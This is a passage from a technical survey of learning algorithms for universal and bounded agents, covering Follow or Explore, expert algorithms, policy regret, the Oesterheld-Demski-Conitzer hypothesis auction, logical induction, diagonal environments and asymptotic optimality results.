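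FoE runs only the program in control, whereas AIXItl runs about 2^l programs in every cycle. But FoE has to gain experience with each program separately, which takes a very long time.

### What the convergence rate means

An error of T^(−1/10) falls to 0.1 only when T reaches 10^10. At a thousand rounds per second, that takes almost four months. Halving the error requires 1,024 times as many rounds. Poland and Hutter state that a different analysis improves the rate to T^(−1/3+ε) for any small ε > 0, but with an even larger power of 1/w. The table leaves out ε and all constants.

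| Error per round | Rounds at T^(−1/10) | Rounds at T^(−1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 10^10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10^20 | 10^6 |

The improved rate is close to the best possible for this design. FoE learns only from exploratory steps, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that the regret of such algorithms can grow as fast as T^(2/3).

For the class of all programs, however, the constants matter far more than the rate. A 10-bit program becomes active only at step 2^160, or about 10^48. For that program, the term (1/w)^22 is 2^220, and (1/w)^22/T falls below 0.1 only after about 10^67 rounds. Even a 1-bit program would become active only at step 65,536, and the published algorithm doesn't define what FoE does before the first expert becomes active. Using a fixed default action until then would fix this omission without affecting the long-run result.

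Poland and Hutter acknowledge the problem with an example. A good strategy that takes only 500 bits to write down gets a weight of 2^−500, which is indistinguishable from zero in practice. They consider the bounds relevant at most for small classes of equally weighted experts.

A better analysis can't remove this long wait entirely. Auer and colleagues proved that if the master sees only the loss of the expert it followed, its regret among n equally weighted experts can be on the order of √n. If the experts are the 2^100 strings of 100 bits, that is about 10^15. The number of rounds FoE needs therefore grows exponentially with program length l, as AIXItl's computation does with its factor of 2^l, although the exponent in this lower bound is smaller. AIXItl avoids the wait by relying on the programs' own claims, and an auction among hypotheses can combine such claims with observed rewards.

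### FoE in small games

In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (2005), Poland and Hutter tested FoE on a class of 16 experts, small enough to be practical. The class had one expert for each way of choosing a move from the two players' moves in the previous round. They used a faster variant of FoE that learns from every step, and compared it with a Bayesian agent that plans like AIXI but considers only simple models of its opponent. Both played the prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

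The Bayesian agent soon learned to cooperate with tit for tat. It never learned to cooperate with an opponent that required three cooperative moves in a row, because it didn't plan far enough ahead for the attempt to look worthwhile. FoE learned much more slowly, over thousands of rounds, but it learned to cooperate with this opponent. Two copies of FoE usually ended up defecting against each other.

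Poland and Hutter doubt that any single balance between exploring and using what one knows is best in every environment. They also consider FoE too defensive for most practical tasks, because it keeps exploring bad experts long after it has identified them. They find this exploration acceptable only if all the experts are good to begin with. *Non-myopic learning in repeated stochastic games* (2014) takes this approach with a method called MEGA, which reduces a complex game to a handful of high-level strategies and then uses an expert algorithm to choose among them.

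### Mistakes that nobody can undo

For each period, FoE's bound counts what expert i would have lost if it had taken control at the beginning of that period, after everything FoE had already done. Poland and Hutter describe this as putting the expert "in our situation". The bound therefore does not compare FoE with an expert that had acted alone from the start.

They illustrate the difference with an environment that has two experts, one who always prays and one who always curses. As long as the agent prays, it stays in heaven and loses nothing. After a single curse, it goes to hell and loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does. If FoE first curses in round 10 of 1,000, it loses 990, whereas the praying expert alone would have lost nothing. But if the praying expert took over from round 11, it would also lose 1 in every round, so FoE has no regret in the sense of the theorem.

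An agent could avoid this by never cursing, but it would then fail in the opposite environment, where praying leads to hell. Without prior knowledge, no algorithm does well in both.

The theorem is more informative about environments in which the agent can recover from mistakes. Against tit for tat, one cooperative move restores cooperation after a defection, so an expert that takes over late does almost as well as one that acted from the start. Poland and Hutter generalise this to environments whose states change according to fixed probabilities. If some computable strategy can always reach an ideal sequence of states within a fixed number of steps, FoE's average performance approaches the optimum.

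The number of steps needed for recovery must not keep growing. Suppose an agent in hell at time t can return to heaven by praying t times in a row. At step 10,000, FoE would have to pray 10,000 times without interruption, but it would explore about 900 times in that time. If the two experts have equal weights, about half of these exploratory steps would be curses. According to Poland and Hutter, FoE almost surely ends up in hell forever.

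### De Farias and Megiddo's finite class

The Strategic Experts Algorithm, which de Farias and Megiddo introduced before FoE, is simpler and works with a finite set of experts. In phase i, it explores with probability 1/i and otherwise follows the expert with the highest average reward. Each time it chooses an expert, it follows that expert for one round longer than it did the last time. An expert's average includes only the rewards earned while the algorithm was following that expert.

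With probability 1, the algorithm's long-run average reward is at least as high as any expert's long-run average in its own phases. This guarantee holds against any opponent, but it has the same weakness as FoE's, because a good expert's phases may come after a fatal mistake.

To compare the algorithm's reward with what an expert would have earned alone, de Farias and Megiddo assume that the opponent is "flexible": for each expert, the average reward over s rounds is within c/s^τ of the same limit, whatever the history, for some constants c and τ > 0.25. Tit for tat is flexible with respect to the two experts in the example. Always cooperating earns an average between 3 − 3/s and 3, and always defecting earns between 1 and 1 + 4/s. The algorithm therefore learns to earn an average of at least 3.

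They also describe an opponent against whom this is impossible. In the game of matching pennies, the player and the opponent each show heads or tails, and the player wins 1 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match. The opponent has a secret sequence of, say, 20 moves. If the player's first 20 moves reproduce it, the opponent shows tails forever, and the player can win every round by showing heads. Otherwise, the opponent plays at random forever, and the player's average winnings are 0. One expert may know the sequence, but an algorithm that doesn't know which expert to trust has only one attempt. If it guesses the moves at random, its chance of reproducing the sequence is about one in a million.

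In *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, de Farias and Megiddo bound the number of phases the method needs. This number grows exponentially with the number of experts and the required precision if the exploration probability is 1/i, but only polynomially if it is i^(−α) for some α between 0 and 1. Poland and Hutter's criticism that this work gives no rate of convergence therefore applies only to the first paper.

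They also replace flexibility with a weaker notion, the average reward that an expert can secure from any history, and prove that their method achieves at least the highest such value among the experts. This result doesn't require flexibility, but it doesn't solve the problem of irreversible mistakes. In the heaven and hell example, the praying expert can't secure any reward after a curse, so its value is the same as the cursing expert's.

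### Opponents with a limited memory

Arora and colleagues define a measure that does count irreversible mistakes. Policy regret is the player's loss minus the loss it would have suffered by playing the best alternative from the start, with the opponent reacting to that alternative. In the heaven and hell example, a curse in round 10 of 1,000 leads to a policy regret of 990.

They then prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Take any player with two actions and let y be the action it is more likely to choose first. The opponent gives a loss of 1 in every later round if the player started with y, and 0 otherwise. The player starts with y at least half of the time, so its expected loss is at least half the number of later rounds, whereas always playing the other action would give no loss in those rounds. The player's usual regret over those rounds is still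 zero, because the action it plays in a later round doesn't affect that round's loss.

The result changes if the opponent remembers only the player's last m actions. The player can then repeat each action for a batch of rounds and give only the average loss to a standard bandit algorithm. In each batch, the losses in at most m rounds depend on actions from earlier batches. For T = 1,000,000 rounds, a suitable batch is about 100 rounds long. If m = 1, as with tit for tat, only about one round in a hundred is then affected. The policy regret grows like T^(2/3), so the regret per round shrinks like T^(−1/3).

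| | Strategic Experts Algorithm | Follow or Explore | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | finite set of strategies | up to all programs within a growing time limit | constant actions |
| Time with one candidate | grows each time it is chosen | grows like t^(1/16) | fixed in advance |
| Condition for matching a candidate that acts alone | flexible opponent | environment allows recovery | opponent with limited memory |
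| Rate per round | bounds in the second paper | T^(−1/10), improvable to T^(−1/3+ε) | T^(−1/3) |

Repeating an action in batches does not by itself teach a player to use policies that react to the opponent. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study the broader setting of games with changing states, where the player chooses among whole policies. They show that efficient learning is impossible if the opponent has unlimited memory or changes how it reacts over time. Even without these difficulties, learning remains hard if the player has exponentially many policies, as a universal agent does. They obtain a policy regret of order √T by also assuming that the opponent reacts similarly to similar policies.

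In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) argue that a memory limit on past actions is too restrictive for games, because an early move can affect play long after both players have forgotten it. For example, if two players use tit for tat and one defects once by mistake, they take turns defecting forever, although each remembers only one round.

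Liu and colleagues' measure, repeated policy regret, lets both the player and the alternative strategy react to the history. Two players who always use tit for tat have low regret by this measure, whereas their usual regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Without restrictions on the strategies, repeated policy regret also grows that fast in the worst case. They therefore limit how strongly strategies can depend on the history, so that players behave similarly after similar histories. This excludes an opponent who never forgives a single early move.

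## An auction among bounded hypotheses

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses an auction to judge programs by both their claims, as AIXItl does, and their results, as Follow or Explore does. In every round, each candidate program recommends an option and promises a reward. The highest bidder determines what the agent does, pays its bid in a virtual currency, and receives whatever reward the agent gets.

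### When taking the best option is impossible

In standard decision theory, an agent should take the option with the highest expected reward. The theory assumes the agent is logically omniscient, meaning it knows every mathematical truth. Oesterheld and colleagues give two examples of what goes wrong when an agent lacks this knowledge.

In the first, an agent can either take 0.6 for certain or receive the 10^100th binary digit of π as its reward. Under the standard theory, the agent can only compute the digit and choose it if it is 1. Computing it is probably infeasible for any real computer. If nobody can predict the digit better than a coin toss, 0.6 is the sensible choice, but this doesn't follow from the theory.

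The second example, the Simplified Adversarial Offer, has two options. Option a₀ always pays 1/2. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses a₀ in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a deterministic agent knows what its program will choose. If the program chooses a₀, then a₁ would pay 1 and is the better option. If the program chooses a₁, then a₁ pays 0 and a₀ is better. The agent therefore can't meet the requirement to take the best option, however much computation it has. The example is artificial, but in games between agents that predict each other, payoffs can also depend on predictions of an agent's choice.

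The contradiction arises from asking what reward the other option would have given. An agent that looks only at the rewards it has received finds that it gets 1/2 whenever it takes a₀ and 0 whenever it takes a₁, so it can learn to take a₀ without contradiction. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore require an agent to learn to choose well over a long series of problems, rather than to choose well in a single one.

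### The setting and the two conditions

In round t, the agent receives a finite set of options, chooses one, and gets a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The rewards of the other options need not be defined. Later problems may depend on earlier choices, but the agent tries to maximise only the reward of the current round, so its horizon is one cycle.

A hypothesis h is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promise between 0 and 1 in each round. The agent outputs its choice and its own estimate of the reward each round. The comparison class is a set of hypotheses, for example all those that stay within some limit on computing time.

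The first condition is that the agent does not overestimate in the long run. For every ε > 0, the following must hold for all sufficiently large T:

(1/T) · Σ (estimateₜ − rₜ) ≤ ε, summed over rounds 1 to T

The second condition concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent expects. The agent rejects h in a round if h's promise is higher than the agent's estimate. It tests h in some of the rounds in which it takes the option that h recommends. The record of h after T rounds is

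record_T(h) = Σ (rₜ − promiseₜ(h)), summed over the tests of h up to round T

The agent covers h if it rejects h only finitely often, or if record_T(h) falls without limit over the rounds T in which it rejects h. An agent that does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the class is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA).

Either condition is trivial on its own, since an agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, or avoid rejecting any hypothesis by always estimating 1. Together they determine what the agent does in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One hypothesis always recommends a₀ and promises a reward of 1/2. Every test of it gives exactly 1/2, so its record stays at 0 and the agent may reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 1/2 from some round on. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must also approach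 at least 1/2, which is possible only if it takes a₀ in almost every round.

The agent has to decide before it sees the reward whether a round counts as a test. Otherwise it could count only the unlucky rounds and reject an accurate hypothesis about a coin toss.

### How the auction works

The agent numbers the hypotheses 1, 2, 3, … and keeps an account for each, which starts at 0. Round t then has four steps:

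1. Each active hypothesis bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is lower.
2. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward rₜ.
4. Every active hypothesis i receives an allowance A(t, i), whether or not it won.

Each hypothesis must receive an infinite total allowance, so that the agent keeps giving it chances. But the average amount the agent hands out per round must tend to 0, because hypotheses can spend this money on false promises. One suitable choice is A(t, i) = 1/(t · i²), with hypothesis i becoming active in round i + 1.

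In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld explains that the agent can't give every hypothesis ten dollars at the start because, with infinitely many hypotheses, there would always be more with money to spend on nonsensical bids.

### Four rounds with two hypotheses

Suppose the agent faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer in every round. Hypothesis 1 always recommends a₁ and promises 1, while hypothesis 2 always recommends a₀ and promises 0.5. Both are active from the start. In round t, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(t · i²), so hypothesis 1 gets four times as much as hypothesis 2. The table gives their wealth at the beginning of each round. Hypothesis 1 wins the tie in round 1.

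| Round | Wealth of 1 | Wealth of 2 | Bid of 1 | Bid of 2 | Option taken | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a₁ | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | a₁ | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 | a₁ | 0 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.458 | 0.333 | 0.458 | a₀ | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.583 | 0.563 | 0.583 | 0.5 | a₁ | 0 |

The last row shows the result of round 4 and what happens next. In round 2, hypothesis 1 bids its entire wealth of 1 and gets nothing back, so it has only its new allowance of 0.5 left. The same happens in round 3. In round 4, it can no longer outbid hypothesis 2, which pays 0.458 and gets back 0.5.

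Hypothesis 1 wins again in round 5, but its allowance keeps shrinking. From then on, hypothesis 2 always bids 0.5 and gets 0.5 back whenever it wins, so its wealth never falls. Hypothesis 1 has to save more than 0.5 from its allowance for each further win, and it loses all of its wealth when it wins. The wait between its wins grows by a factor of about 1.65 each time. Its next wins come in rounds 8, 13, 22 and 36, and it wins only 28 of the first million rounds. The agent's average reward over those million rounds is about 0.49999.

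Any hypothesis that promises more than it delivers goes broke, because it loses the difference between its bid and the reward each time it wins, and only the allowance replaces the loss. A hypothesis that promises too little makes a profit when it wins, but others with more accurate promises can outbid it. With enough competition, the winning bids therefore approach the rewards that the hypotheses can deliver.

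A hypothesis can also specialise. It might bid only when a chess endgame comes up and promise 0 otherwise, so its failures elsewhere don't use up its wealth. Oesterheld points out in the interview that regret-based methods usually learn only which expert is best overall.

### Why both conditions hold

The proof that the agent doesn't overestimate only requires adding up the hypotheses' wealth. All wealth comes from allowances and rewards, and hypotheses lose it only by paying bids. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so wealth never becomes negative. The sum of all winning bids therefore cannot exceed the sum of all rewards by more than the total allowance. With the allowance above, the total allowance is at most about 12.3 after 1,000 rounds and 23.7 after a million. The agent's average overestimate is therefore at most about 0.0123 after 1,000 rounds and 0.000024 after a million, even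 with infinitely many hypotheses.

For the second condition, the agent counts the rounds that h wins as tests of h. If it rejects h in round T, then h's wealth must be lower than its promise, because otherwise h could have bid the full promise. Its wealth is therefore below 1. But h's wealth is at least its total allowance plus its record, so

record_T(h) < 1 − total allowance of h up to round T

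The total allowance grows without limit, so if the agent rejects h infinitely often, h's record must fall without limit over those rounds. The agent also can't stop testing h, because h would then eventually accumulate enough allowance to bid its full promise and would win the next time that promise exceeded the agent's estimate.

The promises are essential. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a simpler agent that compares the average rewards of several policies. Suppose the agent chooses from a set of numbers each round and receives the chosen number as its reward. One policy always takes the highest number. Another takes the lowest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the highest. If the agent tests the first policy mostly when all numbers are low, the second will have the better average even though it never chooses a higher number than the first would. For any deterministic rule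 about when to test, some series of problems biases the results. Follow or Explore avoids this by testing at random. In the auction, the first policy can promise exactly the highest number on offer, and it keeps that promise in every test.

### The cost theorem

Suppose that every hypothesis in the class needs O(g(t)) steps in round t, where g grows at least as fast as log t, and that a computer can list all these hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some BRIA covering the class needs only

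O(g(t) · q(t)) steps in round t

Here q can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly, as long as one can compute it in O(g(t)) steps. If the hypotheses take quadratic time, for example, the agent can run in t² · log log t.

The auction takes little computation, since the agent only has to run the active hypotheses, find the highest bid and update the accounts. The factor q(t) accounts for the number of active hypotheses and the largest constant in their O(g(t)) bounds. Both must grow without limit so that every hypothesis eventually takes part, but the designer can make them grow as slowly as desired.

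This extra factor is necessary. If the class contains all hypotheses computable in O(g(t)), no BRIA for it runs in O(g(t)), provided that the agent has at least two options and an estimate below 1 in infinitely many rounds. Suppose that one did. Then a hypothesis in the class could compute the agent's choice in each of these rounds, recommend a different option and promise 1, while promising 0 in all other rounds. The agent would reject this hypothesis infinitely often but never take its recommendation in those rounds, so it could not test the promise of 1. The hypothesis's record could therefore never fall, and the agent would not cover it.

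### The delay before long programs count

Unlike AIXItl, the auction has no factor of 2^l in its asymptotic computation time, because it starts with a few hypotheses and adds others over time. If log₂ t hypotheses are active in round t, the agent runs about 20 in round one million. But the millionth hypothesis, which might be a 20-bit program, doesn't enter until round 2^1,000,000.

Activating hypotheses sooner requires more computation in each round, and a newcomer still needs enough money to outbid established hypotheses. Suppose an established hypothesis always bids 0.5 and a newcomer could earn 0.9. The newcomer has to save more than 0.5 from its allowance before its first win. After that, it gains about 0.4 per win and can soon bid its full promise. The table shows how long the saving takes if hypothesis i enters in round i + 1, for two allowances that meet both requirements.

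| Allowance | Average overestimate after a million rounds, at most | Wait for hypothesis 10 | Wait for hypothesis 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t · i²) | 0.00002 | 5 · 10^22 rounds | about 10^(2.2 · 10^11) rounds |
| 1/(√t · i²) | 0.003 | 800 rounds | 6 · 10^22 rounds |

The larger allowance shortens the wait enormously, but it also lets bad hypotheses win more often. Oesterheld describes this tradeoff in the interview. How quickly the agent learns depends on when it first gives the right hypothesis enough money and on how much it gives all the others.

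No allowance can remove the exponential delay. To give 0.5 to each of 2^20 hypotheses while handing out at most 0.01 per round on average, the agent needs about 52 million rounds. Each additional bit of program length doubles this number. The factor of 2^l now multiplies the number of rounds instead of the computation in each round, much as it did with Follow or Explore. The delay does not appear in the cost theorem because the theorem fixes a hypothesis and then lets t grow without limit.

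### Guaranteed rewards and lotteries

The result for the Simplified Adversarial Offer holds more generally. Suppose that one efficient program can, in every round, pick out an option and compute a number Lₜ such that the option yields a reward of at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it. Then, in the long run, the average reward of any BRIA that covers all efficient hypotheses is at least the average of Lₜ. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of Lₜ. Its record never falls below 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely often.

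Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as protection against schemes that extract money from an agent through a series of bad bets. If the agent can always get a certain amount, it will learn to get at least that much on average. The agent doesn't need a proof that Lₜ is a valid bound, so a program that AIXItl would reject for lack of a proof can gain influence here if following it yields the rewards it predicts.

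A similar result covers lotteries. If an option's payoffs are independent random draws, and an efficient program can compute their expected values, then with probability 1 the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of these values. The proof uses a hypothesis that predicts slightly less than the expected value, so with enough tests its record rises despite unlucky rounds.

The result extends to payoffs that are fixed but look random to a bounded agent. This requires that no efficient method can select in advance an infinite set of rounds in which the average payoff differs from the stated mean. (The published formula omits the division by the number of rounds, but the proof includes it.) Methods that use as much computing time as the agent must count as efficient. If the condition covered only methods limited to the hypotheses' computing time, the agent's choice of test rounds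 could still favour rounds with below-average payoffs.

This settles the π example, at least for a series of such choices. Suppose the agent can take the 2^t-th binary digit of π or a known amount xₜ in round t. If the digits are random in the required sense, the agent learns to take the digit when xₜ is below 0.5 and the known amount when it is above. Whether the digits are that unpredictable is an open question. Oesterheld and colleagues know of no proof that predicting the nth digit better than chance takes on the order of n steps.

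### Logical induction

A market for beliefs partly inspired the auction. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues' *Logical Induction* (2016) treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. Their shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), defines a logical inductor as a market in which no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the market kept pricing "this decimal digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents, a trader could sell such shares forever at a profit. The price must therefore approach 10 cents if no polynomial-time trader can predict the digits.

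Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. In the limit, its probabilities for sequences of bits are at least a constant times those of Solomonoff's universal distribution. But they call their algorithm impractical and note that it does not make decisions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a given task requires.

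Oesterheld attributes the difference in computation to how the market sets prices. Traders submit rules for how much they would buy at each price, and the algorithm has to find prices that fit all the rules at once, whereas the auction only has to find the highest number in a list.

Testing does less harm in the market, however, because a new trader with a few cents barely moves the prices, and its predictions can be checked against what happens. An agent can only learn whether advice was good by following it. An agent that uses the auction therefore keeps following bad advice forever, although less and less often. When choosing a price for a bet on a coin toss, it would choose 50 cents in almost all rounds but would return to every other price infinitely often. This exploration can be disastrous when a single mistake is irreversible, as in the example of heaven and hell.

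### Agents that predict each other

Newcomb's problem is the standard philosophical example of an environment that predicts the agent. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, the agent takes the first option with probability p. The first option gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and the second gives p/4 more. An agent that minimises regret learns to take the second option, which reduces p to 0 and its reward to 1/4. The auction agent is deterministic, so whenever it takes the first option, p is 1 and the reward is 3/4. A hypothesis that promises 3/4 for the first option is therefore accurate, and the auction agent learns to take that option.

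When two BRIAs play a game against each other, the conditions allow many outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. (Dividing the rewards by 5 fits them to the range from 0 to 1.) Oesterheld and colleagues prove that each agent's long-run average reward is at least what it can guarantee itself, and that for any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than that, some pair of BRIAs comes arbitrarily close to it. Two such agents can therefore cooperate almost all the time, although each cares only about the current round.

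We can learn little about the auction from this result, as its proof shows. In a simple version, both agents always estimate 2.5 and cooperate in 98 per cent of rounds. In each remaining round, one agent tests a hypothesis that promises more than 2.5 while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 5 then earns 1, so the agent can justify rejecting it forever. But the same procedure rejects a hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 3, which would be accurate in rounds without tests. The agents cooperate because their designer arranged the tests to produce this outcome.

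The auction's behaviour in such games is less clear. Oesterheld told Filan that two exact copies learn to cooperate, because whenever one defects, the other does too. Cooperation can fail if hypotheses can make the two agents act differently, for instance by looking at a random pixel on a wall. In his experiments, the agents generally learned to defect, but the hypotheses were simple and did not try to coordinate. Different versions of the paper contain different theorems about games. The conclusion of the 2023 version still says that the theory justifies Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its action alone. However, that version's theorem also allows mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which is not a Nash equilibrium.

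### Plans that take more than one round

The most serious limitation for a universal agent is the horizon of one cycle. Against tit for tat, defecting pays 5 if the agent cooperated in the previous round and 1 if it defected. If a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises these amounts, its promises are always met. By the theorem on guaranteed rewards, the agent must earn at least the average of these promises in the long run. Cooperating always earns less than the promise, either 3 instead of 5 or 0 instead of 1. The agent must therefore defect in almost all rounds, so its average reward falls to 1, whereas always cooperating would earn 3 per round. Follow or Explore can avoid this with its longer periods.

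If the agent's life consists of separate episodes, the agent can treat each episode as one round and auction off complete policies. For a single continuous life, Oesterheld suggests in the interview that hypotheses could bid on discounted future reward, with each round of delay multiplying a reward's value by 0.9. The winner would then receive its payment gradually over the following rounds. He thinks this would probably work but has not analysed it in detail. One difficulty is that a hypothesis with a good 100-round plan can't rely on winning all the later auctions. A bad hypothesis may win one and interrupt the plan, so the good one has to promise less from the start.

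Selling the whole plan in one auction creates a different problem. Suppose a plan pays 0.9 or 0.1, depending on a coin toss after its first step, so a hypothesis can afford to bid 0.5 for it. If others may take over the plan by paying slightly more than 0.5, they will do so only when the toss leads to 0.9. The original buyer then gets about 0.5 after a good toss and 0.1 after a bad one, which averages 0.3, so it can no longer afford its bid. If nobody may take over, a hypothesis that bought a long, mediocre plan can keep out hypotheses with better plans until its own plan ends.

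## Limits that hold for every computable agent

Each construction so far needs a long search for proofs, an enormous amount of computation per cycle or a very large number of rounds to achieve its guarantee. Better designs might reduce some of these requirements, but other limits apply to every computable agent. Several of those limits follow from one simple construction.

### The diagonal environment

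If a computer can run an agent that chooses between left and right without using randomness, an environment can contain a copy of that agent. In each cycle, the environment runs the copy on the history so far. It gives a reward of 0 if the agent takes the same action as the copy, and 1 if it takes the other. The agent always acts like its copy, so it never receives a reward, while a policy that always takes the opposite action to the copy receives 1 in every cycle. Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is incomputable uses a similar environment.

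Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, applies the same idea to predicting bits. For any predictor, he defines a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the prediction. For example, suppose a predictor always guesses the bit that has appeared more often so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. The sequence built against it is 101010…, and it gets every bit wrong. A different predictor, which repeats the bit before last, would get every bit of this sequence right from the third bit on.

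Making the predictor random doesn't solve the problem. Legg points out that the sequence can then consist of the bits the predictor is less likely to name, as in the earlier argument about speed priors, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

### How slow the diagonal environment is

The diagonal environment for AIXItl is a short program because it only adds a comparison of two actions to AIXItl's short code. Suppose again that l = 100, t = 10^9 and l_P = 10,000.

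But this program needs roughly 2^100 · 10^9 ≈ 10^39 steps per cycle to simulate AIXItl, which would take about 4 · 10^22 years at a billion steps per second. Before the first cycle, it must also repeat AIXItl's setup, which takes about 10^3018 steps.

A program that simulated AIXItl in order to do the opposite would take as long as AIXItl does. If the comparison class is limited to programs that use at most 10^9 steps per cycle, this program is far outside it, so AIXItl's failure to match it doesn't contradict the theorem.

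A program within the bounds might still do well without simulating AIXItl. If AIXItl mostly goes right, a program that always goes left would often collect the reward. This is also consistent with the theorem, because the theorem compares claims about an average over all environments, and the diagonal environment contributes very little to that average.

The other guarantees also hold in diagonal environments. When an agent uses the auction, every recommendation it follows in its diagonal environment gives a reward of 0, so every hypothesis that predicts a positive reward is wrong. Follow or Explore chooses at random, so the environment can penalise only the more likely action, and the algorithm loses at least about half the time. Its loss bound implies that no expert within the time limit would have done much better in its place in the long run.

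In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note that the diagonal environment is roughly as complex as the agent, and that the world is generally not built to defeat one particular agent. They add that an environment containing another learning agent could lead to an endless arms race in complexity.

### Optimal behaviour in the long run

Instead of matching bounded programs, an agent could aim to act optimally in every computable environment eventually, however long it takes to learn. Lattimore and Hutter study this aim for deterministic environments with rewards between 0 and 1. They multiply the reward in cycle k by a discount factor γₖ and scale values so that receiving 1 in every future cycle always has a value of 1. Let hₙ be the history before cycle n, V*(hₙ) the highest value that any policy could achieve from there, and V^π(hₙ) the agent's own value. The agent's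 shortfall is

gapₙ = V*(hₙ) − V^π(hₙ)

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if gapₙ tends to 0 in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average (gap₁ + … + gapₙ)/n tends to 0. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time steps on which it makes them tends to 0.

For the class of all deterministic computable environments, Lattimore and Hutter prove the following about agents that don't use randomness:

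| Discount factor | Strong optimality | Weak optimality |
|---|---|---|
| γₖ = γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1 | impossible | possible, but not for a computable agent |
| γₖ = 1/(k(k + 1)) | impossible | impossible |

No computable agent can be optimal in either sense, because the gap in the diagonal environment is 1 in every cycle. Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether a computable agent with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, but consider it unlikely. Legg's remark about randomised predictors appears to rule this out. An environment can estimate the agent's probabilities and reward only the less likely action, so the agent earns at most about 1/2 per cycle, while the best policy earns 1.

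### Why exploration has to continue

No agent without randomness can be strongly optimal, even an incomputable one, because it would have to stop exploring. Suppose that going up always pays 1/2, going down pays 0, and γ = 0.99. About a quarter of the total discount weight then falls on the next 29 cycles. Whenever the agent begins a run of 29 moves down, its value is at most about 3/8 instead of 1/2, so a strongly optimal agent can make only finitely many such runs. Now suppose a second environment is identical until the last of these runs ends, but from then on 29 consecutive moves down unlock a reward of 1 for every further move down. Unlocking this reward is worth about 0.75, but the agent never discovers it, so its value stays at 1/2 or below.

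AIXI has a similar weakness. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not weakly optimal, contrary to Hutter's conjecture, because in some environments it eventually stops exploring.

Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits the history. To keep exploring, it also starts a burst of random actions in cycle k with probability 1/k, and the burst lasts log k cycles. The bursts become rare enough to barely lower the agent's average performance, but long enough to expose any error in its model that matters, since the discount makes rewards beyond a fixed number of cycles negligible.

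This takes an extremely long time. The proof relies on bursts of 230 cycles to rule out an average gap of 0.4 when γ = 0.99. With logarithms to base 2, bursts reach this length around cycle 2^230, or about 10^69, and each has only about a 3 · 10^−70 chance of trying the right sequence of actions.

The agent isn't computable, partly because no program can list exactly the computable environments. If a program can list the class, as with the environments in a programming language in which every program halts, Lattimore and Hutter's method needs only a computer and a source of random numbers. The diagonal environment for that agent then lies outside the class.

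With γₖ = 1/(k(k + 1)), the horizon grows with the agent's age. At cycle 1,000, the next 1,000 cycles count as much as all later ones together. A hidden reward may require 1,000 moves down in a row at cycle 1,000, and a million at cycle one million. Testing for it repeatedly takes up a constant share of the agent's life, so the average gap doesn't vanish. An agent that stops testing may miss the reward forever.

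Random exploration makes strong optimality possible for incomputable agents. In the example with 29 moves, an agent could go down with probability t^(−1/29) in cycle t. This probability tends to 0, so the agent's value in the original environment approaches 1/2, yet with probability 1 it completes infinitely many runs of 29 moves. But the probability of going down is still 62 per cent after a million cycles and falls to 10 per cent only at cycle 10^29.

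*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proves that an agent with a bounded horizon can be strongly optimal with probability 1 in all computable environments, including random ones. The agent explores more often when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. Thompson sampling is a simpler method that draws an environment at random according to its current probability, then follows the best policy for that environment for a while. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between the optimal value and the agent's value tends to 0 for any countable class of environments.

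*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) shows that, for a finite class of environments, an agent can achieve asymptotic optimality by acting as if it were in the most favourable environment that is still plausible. The models of at most l bits and t steps in the bounded mixture form such a class.

These results, like Follow or Explore's guarantee, do not protect an agent from irreversible mistakes, because the gap is the difference in performance between the agent and the best policy from its current position. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that an agent caught in a trap therefore counts as acting optimally.

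### Powerful predictors must be complex

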